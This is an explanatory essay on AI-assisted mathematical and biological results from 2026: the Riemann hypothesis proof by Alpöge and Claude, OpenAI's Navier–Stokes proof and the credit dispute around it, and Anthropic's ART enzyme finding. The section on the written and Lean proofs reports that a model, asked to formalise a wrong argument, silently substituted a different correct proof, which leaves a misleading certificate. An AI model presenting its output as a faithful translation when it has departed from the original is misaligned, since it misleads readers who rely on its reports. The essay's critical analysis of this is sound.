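Alpöge and Claude have proved the Riemann hypothesis and its generalization to Dirichlet L-functions. Mathematicians use these functions to study primes in sequences such as 77, 177, 277, just as they use the zeta function to study primes as a whole. The name "generalized Riemann hypothesis" sometimes covers broader families of functions, for which the question is still open.

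People who distrust Mathlib's definition of the zeta function can look instead at Robin's inequality, a statement about whole numbers that mathematicians have long known is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. This statement is much easier to read. It says that for every *n* above 5,040, the divisors of *n* add up to less than about 1.781 × *n* × ln(ln *n*). Maier reports that volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with existing Lean work to prove this inequality, and that the result passed a full Comparator run.

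Claude wrote both the proof and con-leche, one of the programs that checked it. Breitner supervised the work on con-leche closely, but Claude could in principle have made the same mistake in both. Nanoda and lean4lean address this concern, because other people started those projects and both programs accepted the proof.

### What Claude did and what Alpöge did

Alpöge's note is the main evidence about how much of the work was human, and *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes it at length. Alpöge says he had Claude and himself combine two quite different ideas from a simplified setting, and he found the right place to apply them in the real problem. From there Claude took over more and more of the work. Near the end, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me".

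The argument is based on a method that Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler analogue of the Riemann hypothesis. To show that an equation has few solutions, he constructed a polynomial with a zero repeated many times at each solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at each solution, there can be at most 100 solutions. The method is hard to adapt because whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive suggestion to imitate repetition with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another.

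Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, rightly objects to the many people on social media who thought AI had done this alone. Quanta Magazine's Konstantin Kakaes, in *Transformation*, also thinks this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the model.

Marcus goes further and says that current AI could not have proved the hypothesis by itself. The note doesn't support that, because it shows only that Alpöge guided Claude, not that Claude needed his guidance. Testing this would require giving the same model the same problem without his guidance, or with guidance from a less gifted mathematician, and nobody appears to have published such a test. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, notes that the model is unreleased, so outsiders can't run one.

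According to Maier, Alpöge admits that he hasn't yet mastered large parts of the argument. His timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November, and he could hardly have written those parts himself in that time.

The timeline begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October about determinants related to Stepanov's method, so a rival company's model may have been a third contributor to the ideas. Alpöge hasn't published the full record of his conversations with Claude, which would show much more about who suggested what. He also works for the company that sells Claude, and his announcement came a day after its stock-market debut. He says the cynical reading of that timing is false.

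### Can anyone explain the proof?

As of late November, no one could explain the proof from beginning to end. Claude drafted a written version of more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge decided not to publish. His four-page note didn't help other specialists much. One told Kakaes that "it reads like it was written by an insane person" and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

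Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, has made the most detailed attempt so far to explain it. By 22 November he had a 265-page draft, written with the help of three AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes. It reduces that inequality to thirteen simpler claims, none of which it proves outright. The draft shows how the argument fits together, but readers still have to consult the Lean code to see why the thirteen claims hold.

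Some mathematicians think this is a serious failing. In the *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which appeared online hours before the certification, the Association for Human Mathematics objected that nobody could claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician could confirm "with full certainty" that it was correct. No long proof by humans meets that standard of certainty either, and the checks have since addressed this objection about as well as anyone could. The objection that nobody understands the proof remains fair.

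De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, want to reserve the word "proof" for arguments that people can share and learn from. Under that definition, the Riemann hypothesis doesn't have a proof yet. This disagreement is mostly about a word, but it also raises the question of how much a theorem is worth to mathematicians before they understand it. Thousands of published results that assume the hypothesis became theorems at once. But number theorists also hoped that a proof would teach them new methods, and most of that benefit has yet to come.

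DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, make a related argument about the 722 manuscripts. In 1979 they and a colleague argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and reusing it. That process needs human attention, which is scarce, and they call the October release "industrial pollution" because it used up so much attention at once. Their worry applies more to the manuscripts than to the Riemann hypothesis, which is so famous that dozens of volunteers checked it within a day. Several hundred obscure results are unlikely to each get the same scrutiny. Better tools could make the checking easier, but somebody would still have to read the statements.

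There are signs that explanations can follow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) covers a weaker result from OpenAI's October release. The result rules out zeros in a strip of fixed width next to the line where the real part is 1, and human experts unpacked its proof within two weeks. Alpöge predicted that others would massively simplify his proof. Sernau's simpler version took five days, though it would still fill about 1,500 pages at 50 lines to a page.

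### Simpler proofs and proofs that people understand

Other results from the same autumn gained kinds of support that the Riemann proof so far lacks. A second proof by a different route would help, for instance. Mowshowitz mentions that the mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo has a 940-page manuscript on the Riemann hypothesis, but Masullo says it is far from ready.

AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both announced on 26 October that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of *n* variables to satisfy a list of conditions that involve three variables each. Trying every combination takes 2*ⁿ* attempts. Faster methods exist, but the hypothesis says that for some number *c* greater than 1, every method needs at least *cⁿ* steps in the worst case. Each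 model had reportedly found a method whose running time eventually falls below *cⁿ* for every *c* greater than 1.

*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a Claude model found the core of its method on 16 October with no human input. If that date is right, Claude didn't copy OpenAI's announcement, which came ten days later. The two results are still less independent than those of two isolated people would be, because both models learned from much the same literature. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's refutation came with a Lean proof, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Those researchers already knew the answer, so their work is weak evidence about whether people would have found it unaided. But other specialists can check a short proof by reading it, without trusting Lean,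 OpenAI or Anthropic.

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture has been proved in Lean, and people also understand the proof. The conjecture implies that, for yes-or-no questions about random data, a quantum computer usually can't find the answer with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. The start-up Physical Superintelligence announced a proof in early November, found by a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model. Scott Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. They can therefore explain why the theorem is true and look for other problems on which the same idea might work.

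## Who deserves credit for the Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026, four weeks before it released the 722 manuscripts, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move. OpenAI also released a Lean version of the proof, and the theorem is proved. People still disagree about whether the model found the method unaided and whether OpenAI fairly credited the mathematicians who had been working on the problem.

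The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, modeled as continuous rather than as a collection of molecules. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and meteorologists to forecast the weather. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth under these equations. The alternative is a blow-up, or singularity, in which the speed at some point grows without limit as a particular moment approaches. A real fluid can't move infinitely fast, so a blow-up means the equations have stopped describing it.

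### Infinite speed in finite time

A much simpler equation shows how a speed can become infinite. If an object's speed *v* starts at 1 and increases at the rate *v*², its speed at time *t* is 1/(1 − *t*). The speed is 2 at time 0.5, 10 at time 0.9, and 100 at time 0.99, and it has no finite value at time 1.

Friction can prevent blow-up. If an object's speed *v* changes at the rate *v*² − 2*v*, an object that starts at speed 1 slows down and never blows up. Viscosity, the internal friction of a fluid, has a similar effect in the Navier–Stokes equations. "Ten years ago, nobody believed there was a singularity for Navier-Stokes," the mathematician Diego Córdoba says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

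An outside force can overcome the friction. With a constant force of 5, the rate becomes *v*² − 2*v* + 5, which equals (*v* − 1)² + 4 and is never less than 4. An object that would have stayed at rest without the force instead keeps speeding up and reaches infinite speed at about time 1.02.

The theorem in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) has the same form, but for a fluid in three dimensions. The fluid starts at rest, a smooth force acts on it, and its total energy stays finite, yet it develops a singularity in finite time. The motion is a vortex that spirals inward, growing longer and thinner as it speeds up.

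The problem would be easy if the force didn't have to be smooth. You could choose a motion that blows up and use the equations to calculate the force that would produce it, but that force usually becomes infinite too. In the example with friction, a speed of 1/(1 − *t*) needs a force of 2/(1 − *t*), which has no finite value at time 1. OpenAI's system had to find a motion in which the enormous terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity cancel to leave a smooth force.

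### The version that OpenAI solved

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named the Navier–Stokes problem one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for a solution. Charles Fefferman of Princeton University wrote the official description, which contains four statements. Proving any one of them solves the problem.

| Statement | Space | External force | What someone must prove |
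|---|---|---|---|
| A | Endless in every direction | None | The motion always stays smooth |
| B | Repeating in every direction | None | The motion always stays smooth |
| C | Endless in every direction | Smooth force allowed | For some smooth start and force, no smooth motion continues forever |
| D | Repeating in every direction | Smooth force allowed | For some smooth start and force, no smooth motion continues forever |

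OpenAI's system proved C and D. These allow an external force, so they are not the exact opposites of A and B. A and B could still be true, in which case a fluid with no external force acting on it would always stay smooth.

Scientific American reports that many experts think of the problem without a force, and that some may say OpenAI solved it only through a loophole. It's unclear whether the method can work without a force. This is a fair objection to the claim that OpenAI has answered every important question about blow-up, but a weak one to the claim that it solved the Millennium problem, because Fefferman's wording of the problem had allowed a force for 26 years. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved".

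The Clay Mathematics Institute wrote in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), published on 11 September, that the problem had "apparently been settled", and called its process for evaluating the work and assigning credit "deliberately unhurried". Voss (2026), in *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof*, reports that the prize rules require at least two years of scrutiny. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

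### Two teams and an older idea

The method goes back to Córdoba and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa. In his 2021 dissertation, Martínez-Zoroa developed a way to construct blow-ups with pen and paper, while most specialists were using computer simulations to look for them. According to Quanta Magazine, he and Córdoba build an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution, and combine them into one that blows up. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was rough and would have to be made smooth to meet the terms of the Millennium problem.

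Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic achieved this for the Euler equations. They used several AI models, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge have a Lean-checked proof of blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth force |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a new internal model |
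| 1 September | OpenAI hears rumours that someone has solved two Millennium problems, and starts an effort on all the open ones |
| 3 September | Buckmaster emails a mathematician at OpenAI to explain that he and Alpöge are working independently of their employers |
| 5 September | OpenAI's agents finish the Navier–Stokes proof, about 88 hours after the first agents started |
| 6 September | OpenAI has a Lean version, which took GPT-6 Astra another 17 hours, and contacts the pair |
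| 7 September | Shortly before midnight, Buckmaster publishes a statement about the pair's results and their dealings with OpenAI |
| 8 September | OpenAI announces its proof |

For part of 8 September, outsiders could check only Buckmaster and Alpöge's work. Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* that OpenAI had described its result on a press call, while the pair had posted papers with Lean code. By the next day, The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reported that OpenAI had published the proof with its Lean version.

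Priority is mostly settled. OpenAI recognises that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to prove blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth force. The pair do not claim the full Navier–Stokes theorem, though they say they have an unverified proof of an easier version. OpenAI's agents also proved blow-up for the Euler equations without a force, which is a different theorem.

### Did the model find the method unaided?

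Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already published the general approach, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so the model didn't have to invent it. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on the earlier work. The remaining question is where the model got the extra steps that turned a rough force into a smooth one and dealt with viscosity.

OpenAI's staff also steered the agents a good deal. They gave the four official statements to separate groups of agents and added some easier problems, including the Euler equations. About 100 agents solved the unforced Euler problem in roughly 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others, and they switched to a newer version of the model partway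 through. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once.

The description "the model was given the problem and solved it" leaves out several human decisions, some of which depended on seeing which approaches were working. Those decisions don't mean that a person supplied the mathematics. OpenAI has not published the prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much mathematical advice they contained.

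OpenAI disclosed more about its failures than it had for the unit distance problem. According to The Pioneer, the effort covered all six open Millennium problems, and OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any." Solving one of the six is remarkable, since they include P versus NP. OpenAI hasn't said how many other problems the agents tried.

Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into OpenAI's Codex, so they had reason to wonder whether the model had learned from them. At the press briefing, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied that their work had influenced the proof, saying, "We did not use their prompt or models or proof" (Howlett, 2026, *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*). In its more careful written announcement, OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, but that it "cannot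 rule out" that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. It considers this unlikely.

*Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an essay by an anonymous Belgian researcher who knows Buckmaster slightly, points out that removing names from a conversation leaves the mathematics in it. The essay describes three possibilities. OpenAI could have used the confidential drafts, it could have learned only that a certain direction was promising, or its system could have arrived at a similar method independently.

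If the model worked only from published papers, it completed in under four days a programme that specialists had been pursuing for years. That would be strong evidence of mathematical ability. If OpenAI had heard that the forced version was within reach, the model still did the mathematics, but somebody had told its operators which version to try. That information would have been valuable, because knowing that a problem can be solved justifies spending millions of dollars on one approach.

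If Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts were in the training data, the model may have reproduced the crucial step for making the force smooth. It must still have added something, because the pair had no proof of the full theorem. Even in this worst case for OpenAI's conduct, the model's result would be quite impressive, though much less original.

| Question | OpenAI's account | Buckmaster's account | Evidence that could settle it |
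|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the effort begin? | Staff heard rumours about Millennium problems | It began after news of the pair's work reached OpenAI | Internal messages from that week |
| Did anyone look at the pair's drafts? | No | He doesn't know and accuses nobody | Records of access to user data, and the agents' logs |
| Did the drafts help train the model? | Unlikely, but OpenAI can't rule it out | He asked and got no answer | A search of the training data |

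OpenAI says it later realised that the rumour was about Alpöge and Buckmaster, so both sides agree that news of the pair's work, in some form, prompted OpenAI to start its effort. They haven't established how much the news revealed, and "somebody has solved a Millennium problem" is a much smaller hint than "try a smooth external force".

The timing of the later decision to concentrate on Navier–Stokes also matters. If the Euler agents started with the rest, they finished around 3 or 4 September, about when Buckmaster sent his email. OpenAI says it switched because its agents had just solved a related problem, which is a good reason. It also says it had assigned all four official statements to agents, so the forced versions would have been included anyway. Dated prompts and messages would show whether staff began to favour the forced approach after learning more about the pair.

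OpenAI argues that its proofs differ significantly from Buckmaster and Alpöge's, and notes that in the Euler case even the theorems differ. But the suspicion is mainly about Navier–Stokes, and Howlett says OpenAI's method there is similar to theirs. That similarity isn't strong evidence of copying, since both teams could have got the method from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

Specialists could make some progress without OpenAI's logs, because both teams' proofs are public. They could look for details that the two proofs share but the earlier papers lack, such as an unusual trick for smoothing the force. A close match would be suspicious. Finding none would make it less likely that the model had memorised the drafts, though it couldn't rule out a hint about which direction to take.

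OpenAI could run a better test by searching its training data for passages from the drafts. It could also rerun the problem on a model that had never received the drafts, using a copy of the internet from before 7 September. This kind of baseline comparison will get harder for outsiders over time, because newer models will probably have been trained on the published solution.

OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all the prompts it used. That would help answer the question about human steering, but prompts can't show what a model learned in training.

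### Was the credit fair?

Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa have the strongest claim to more credit. Fefferman called them the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics. The main text of OpenAI's announcement names neither of them, although it mentions Jean Leray's work from 1934. Even without a full bibliography, OpenAI could easily have included a sentence about the people whose approach its system completed.

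The proof lists OpenAI as its only author. According to the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), the paper acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models produced it together. With only a company name on the title page, readers can't tell who chose the strategy or which people worked on the proof, and those people lose individual credit.

Buckmaster also objects to how OpenAI dealt with him. According to the anonymous essay, he says OpenAI made two proposals. One was for the pair to publish their Euler result first, followed by OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. The other was for Buckmaster alone to write up OpenAI's proof, leaving out Alpöge because he works for Anthropic. He also says that when he threatened to go public, he was asked why he would ruin his career. Bubeck called the accusations against him false and inflammatory. OpenAI says it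 offered a joint announcement that would recognise the pair's priority.

Outsiders can't decide between these versions from the public record. If OpenAI did propose to exclude Alpöge because of his employer, that was unfair, since authorship should depend on what someone contributed. But it wouldn't help determine whether the model had copied him.

Quanta Magazine reports that the pair had planned to spend longer on a readable write-up but rushed it out after OpenAI heard about their progress. Buckmaster apologised for one of the three papers, which he said "can only be described as AI slop".

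Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the wider question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. OpenAI's admission that it can't rule out indirect use is honest, but it will not reassure a researcher with an unfinished proof.

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published an open letter called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. As Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, they argued that mathematics aims at "conceptual understanding and insight", and that mass-producing AI proofs endangers the human culture behind it. Terence Tao, one of the 25, had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier.

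According to *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告：AI与数学正在出现“严重错位”* (2026), a summary by the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经, the medallists also wrote in their letter that hurried announcements had left too little time to write results up properly and cite earlier work, causing serious problems of attribution and plagiarism. This is a reasonable complaint about how companies release results, but it doesn't show that OpenAI took anything from Buckmaster and Alpöge.

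By 18 September the letter had more than 7,000 signatures, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). One of the two responses came from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, who predicted that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He argued that people have repeatedly changed their idea of what counts as a proof, and that a village of mathematicians can learn to interpret what AI systems produce. Nguyen may be right about understanding, but his argument doesn't help decide who deserves credit, because a proof that a village has to interpret still needs to cite the people whose ideas it uses. Timothy Gowers, himself a Fields Medallist, also declined to sign and explained his decision in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026).

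### The written proof and the Lean proof

In October 2026 Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen raised a separate problem. The 165-page written proof and the Lean proof that OpenAI had released do not match everywhere. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the theorem is right: "The Lean code merely tells us that the theorem is correct." They worry that readers may take the Lean code as a guarantee that the written argument is right too.

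They illustrate this with the theorem that the polynomial *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. In their deliberately wrong proof, they factor the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and claim that both factors are at least zero. The factorization is wrong because at *x* = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and the product equals −1. The claim about the factors is also wrong, because *x* − 1 is negative whenever *x* is less than 1.

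Bastounis and colleagues gave this argument to GPT-6 Astra and asked for a Lean version. The model instead returned a correct proof, using the right factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). A square is never negative, and *x* + 1 is at least zero when *x* is at least −1, so the theorem follows. Lean accepted the new proof. Someone who saw the wrong argument next to a Lean certificate could easily think Lean had checked that argument.

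They then found mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. One is in Lemma 8.6, which concerns functions on a surface that repeats in two directions. An operation *N* takes a function's rate of change in a fixed direction, and *N*⁻¹ reverses it. If ‖*F*‖ₘ stands for the largest size reached by *F* and its derivatives up to order *m*, the two versions are:

- Written proof: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *C* ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean proof: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *K* ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₅

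Here *C* and *K* may depend on *m* but not on *F*. The Lean proof's bound is weaker because it needs five more derivatives of *F* than of the output, while the written proof's bound needs four.

The difference comes from how the two proofs add up waves. Any such *F* is a sum of waves of different frequencies. If *F* has *m* + 4 bounded derivatives, a wave of frequency *k* has size at most about 1/*k*^(*m*+4). Reversing *N* can enlarge it by a factor of about *k*, and taking *m* derivatives can enlarge it by *k*^*m*, which leaves 1/*k*³. The number of waves with frequency near *k* is roughly proportional to *k*, so together they contribute about 1/*k*². The sum of 1/*k*² over all whole numbers *k* is finite, so four extra derivatives are enough. Five are also enough, since the contribution falls to 1/*k*³, but with three it would be 1/*k*, and the total would be infinite.

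Lean has not checked the bound stated in the paper. This mismatch looks harmless, because the paper's bound follows from a short argument and the Lean proof doesn't need a bound that strong.

Their second example is harder to assess. It comes from the part of the proof showing that two solutions of the constructed problem must have the same velocity. OpenAI needs a result like this because statement C requires that no solution stays smooth, and finding one that blows up doesn't rule out another that stays smooth. The written proof and the Lean proof bound a pressure term in different ways, and the Lean bound involves an extra quantity. Bastounis and colleagues say the two bounds are hard to compare.

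Such differences can arise because an AI system that translates a proof into Lean keeps revising until Lean accepts the result, and Lean doesn't check whether the result follows the original argument. If the original contains a mistake, the system has to depart from it to succeed. In this case, GPT-6 Astra wrote the Lean version of a proof that a different model had found.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving ambiguities can be harder than any problem a computer can solve. Specialists can still compare one particular paper with its Lean code, as Bastounis and colleagues did, though they found the work slow.

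OpenAI can reply that its code repository is only meant to contain Lean versions of "the results presented in" its papers, not of every step. That is a good defence for the main theorem but a weaker one for Lemma 8.6, which is also a result in the paper. Bastounis and colleagues say the written proof needs the same peer review as any other, but they don't say it contains an error. Mathematicians who want to learn the method, or to work out how much of it came from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, will mostly read the written version.

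## A biological pattern that Anthropic called a discovery

On 23 September 2026, two weeks after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Anthropic reported the first discovery from a biology laboratory it had opened that spring. About 950 Claude agents had searched a DNA database for 21 hours and noticed a repeating pattern next to a known enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says Claude "autonomously discovered" a new enzyme system and calls the pattern "reminiscent of CRISPR", the bacterial defence behind today's best-known gene-editing tool.

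The critics accept that the pattern exists, but some doubt that noticing it counts as a discovery. Another, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen, says his team noticed it first.

### What the agents noticed

The enzyme is a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA (a cell's working copy of its DNA) back into DNA. Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies had identified it. The agents noticed that its gene sits beside a second gene of unknown function and a row of 3 to 21 repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. Anthropic named the combination ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

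Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* why they used a language model. Ordinary search programs sort genes by a preset list of features, so they miss oddities that aren't on it. A human expert can spot such oddities but can't read billions of sequences.

The team asked the agents to find new reverse transcriptase systems among 1.9 billion protein clusters. As Constantin reported in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026), the agents collected about 200,000 clusters of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to read. The discovery of ART began outside the main search, when one agent noticed a repeat "by eye" in the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme. Before reporting the pattern, the agent counted the copies, looked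 for similar systems and checked whether anyone had already published it.

Anthropic wrote that its scientists' involvement "was limited to the initial prompt and the lab work". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) points to a fuller account in the technical report. The search ran without people, but in the next phase "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin, quoted in Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. People also chose reverse transcriptases as the subject and decided which of the 19 reports to pursue. "Autonomously" fairly describes how the agents noticed the repeats, but not the later work that led to the paper.

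### Why CRISPR is a strong comparison

In a CRISPR array, one short sequence repeats many times, with a different stretch of DNA between each copy and the next. Many of those stretches come from viruses that attacked the bacterium or its ancestors. The cell copies the array into short RNAs that each carry one of these stretches. Rockefeller University's *Researchers find CRISPR is capable of even more than we thought* explains that when one of these RNAs recognises an invader's genetic code, it triggers an enzyme that often cuts the invader up. Researchers can supply their own RNA to direct the enzyme to DNA they choose, which is how CRISPR gene editing works.

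A row of repeats beside an enzyme that acts on DNA may therefore be part of a system that people can reprogram. According to Anthropic, only a handful of known systems share ART's features, and all of them are programmable. But ART resembles CRISPR only in its layout. It has none of the genes that accompany CRISPR arrays, and its enzyme family makes DNA rather than cutting it.

CRISPR is famous for what people learned after they noticed the repeats:

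| Step | CRISPR | ART |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices the repeats | 1987 | 2026, or earlier if Mestre is right |
| Somebody finds out what the varying sequences match | 2005 | Not yet |
| An experiment shows what the system does for its owner | 2007 | Not yet |
| Somebody reprograms it to cut chosen DNA | 2012 | Not yet |

### Is noticing the easy part?

The biologist Lucas Harrington made the best-known objection in a post that the head of the drugmaker Eli Lilly endorsed. According to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, he wrote that spotting an odd group of genes and repeats is often easy, and that the discovery comes in working out what the system does.

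Anthropic had said from the start that it didn't know what ART does, so Harrington wasn't correcting a false statement. But some of the coverage did need correcting, because SEJ's *Anthropic AI Is Teaching Itself Biology. Now It's Made Its First Discovery* (2026) quotes the New York Times as reporting enzymes "that work in a new way", which nobody has shown.

There is some evidence that the array has a use. Anthropic's scientists found that it produces a set of distinct short RNAs. In other researchers' published data on one virus, these made up as much as 8 percent of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. A virus probably wouldn't make that much of something useless. But Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that they "have not shown that the RT is active", meaning that they haven't seen the enzyme make DNA from these RNAs or any others.

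Answering Harrington would take several experiments. A laboratory could purify the enzyme, give it the array's RNAs and see whether it copies them into DNA, with a deliberately broken version of the enzyme as a control. It could delete the array from the virus and see whether that changes the course of infection. To test whether ART is programmable, as CRISPR is, it could change one of the repeats and see whether the system acts on something else.

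These experiments can take months or years, and no program can check their results the way Lean checks a proof. A negative result may also settle little. The enzyme might stay inactive in a test tube because it needs a helper molecule that nobody has identified. Deleting the array might change nothing because the array helps only against a rival virus that isn't in the dish.

Other cases also show that researchers can notice a biological pattern without understanding it. Live Science's *188 new types of CRISPR revealed by algorithm* describes a study in which a program flagged 188 kinds of CRISPR system and the researchers tested four of them. One of the four was an entirely new type. Biologists also knew that some bacteria use reverse transcriptases against viruses well before they knew how making DNA could protect a cell. GEN, a biotechnology magazine, reports that Samuel Sternberg's laboratory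 at Columbia University worked out one such mechanism, in which the enzyme builds a new gene that stops the infected cell from growing.

*Antiviral reverse transcriptases reveal the evolutionary origin of telomerase* is an example of a fuller account. It identifies a bacterial system called DRT10, shows that it defends against viruses, and explains how an RNA determines the repeating DNA that the enzyme makes. Feng Zhang's team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did similar work on TIGR-Tas, a family of systems with CRISPR-like repeats that also occurs in bacterial viruses. The McGovern Institute at MIT reports that the team started from the part of a CRISPR enzyme that holds its RNA guide. The team then showed that TIGR-Tas enzymes also use RNA guides to find DNA.

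Zhang read Anthropic's paper before the announcement, called the finding "genuinely intriguing", and said it merited further investigation. These comments are a good reason to do the experiments, but they are much weaker than a claim that ART is the next CRISPR.

On 11 October, Anthropic posted the paper to bioRxiv, a public server for biology papers that haven't been peer reviewed. This made the paper easier to find and comment on, but didn't establish what ART does. When Anthropic updated its announcement page on 28 October, it still described the function as unknown. The laboratory has since published other work, including designs for proteins that bind scorpion toxins. Anthropic's *Investigating vault particles with Claude* (2026), from 4 November, presents the first three-dimensional structure of a vault, a large hollow particle, from the group of simple cells that includes bacteria.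 These results may indicate how productive the laboratory is, but they aren't evidence of ART's function.

### Who saw it first

Mestre told the New York Times that he first came across these enzymes in 2022 in jumbo phages, which are viruses with unusually large genomes. His team nicknamed the enzymes "jumbotrons" and studied them for four years without publishing. "We were aware of these repeats more than one year ago," he said. He later told CNN that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding".

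Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, gave him some support by telling the Times that "many of us know about these systems". It isn't clear whether Shipman meant the repeats or only the enzymes, which were already in the literature. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also acknowledged that a Stanford team had earlier found a system similar in some ways.

Anthropic replied that it was "not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system". Mestre's work was unpublished, so this reply doesn't contradict him, and the agents' literature search couldn't have found his work. With the Erdős problems, by contrast, searchers missed published solutions.

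A dated manuscript could settle most of this. It would have to describe both the repeats and the partner gene, since Anthropic claims both and the enzyme alone was already known. The date should come from someone other than Mestre, such as a university that received a thesis draft or a colleague who received an email. According to Recul, Mestre kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems in a private Claude account. The conversations that worry him may also be good evidence for him, because Anthropic's servers should have recorded when he sent them.

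If the manuscript holds up, Mestre noticed the pattern first, but Anthropic published it first. Scientists usually give formal priority to whoever publishes first, since nobody can check or use an unpublished result, but Anthropic would still have good reason to acknowledge his work. The statement "Claude appears to be the first to notice" would be false. As of mid-October, outsiders had no way to compare the two sets of evidence.

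### Could Claude have learned it from Mestre?

Mestre's team regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and shared unpublished findings with it. He told the Times he was concerned that Anthropic had used this information to train later models. The headline of Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), a Turkish news story, includes the phrase "stolen scientific discovery", which is a stronger claim than Mestre makes. Although he has stopped using Claude, he told CNN that he can't demonstrate that Anthropic took his work and doesn't allege that it did so deliberately. He thinks it more likely that people and earlier research guided the search to a greater extent than "autonomous discovery" implies.

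Anthropic said that Claude was "not trained on any user transcripts" and that its molecular biologists have no access to them. This denial is firmer than OpenAI's in the Navier–Stokes dispute, where OpenAI couldn't rule out that the mathematicians' data had helped improve its models. It is also easier to test, because an outside auditor could search the training data for passages from Mestre's drafts and check the records of who opened his account. Anthropic controls the data and the records, and no such audit appears to have taken place.

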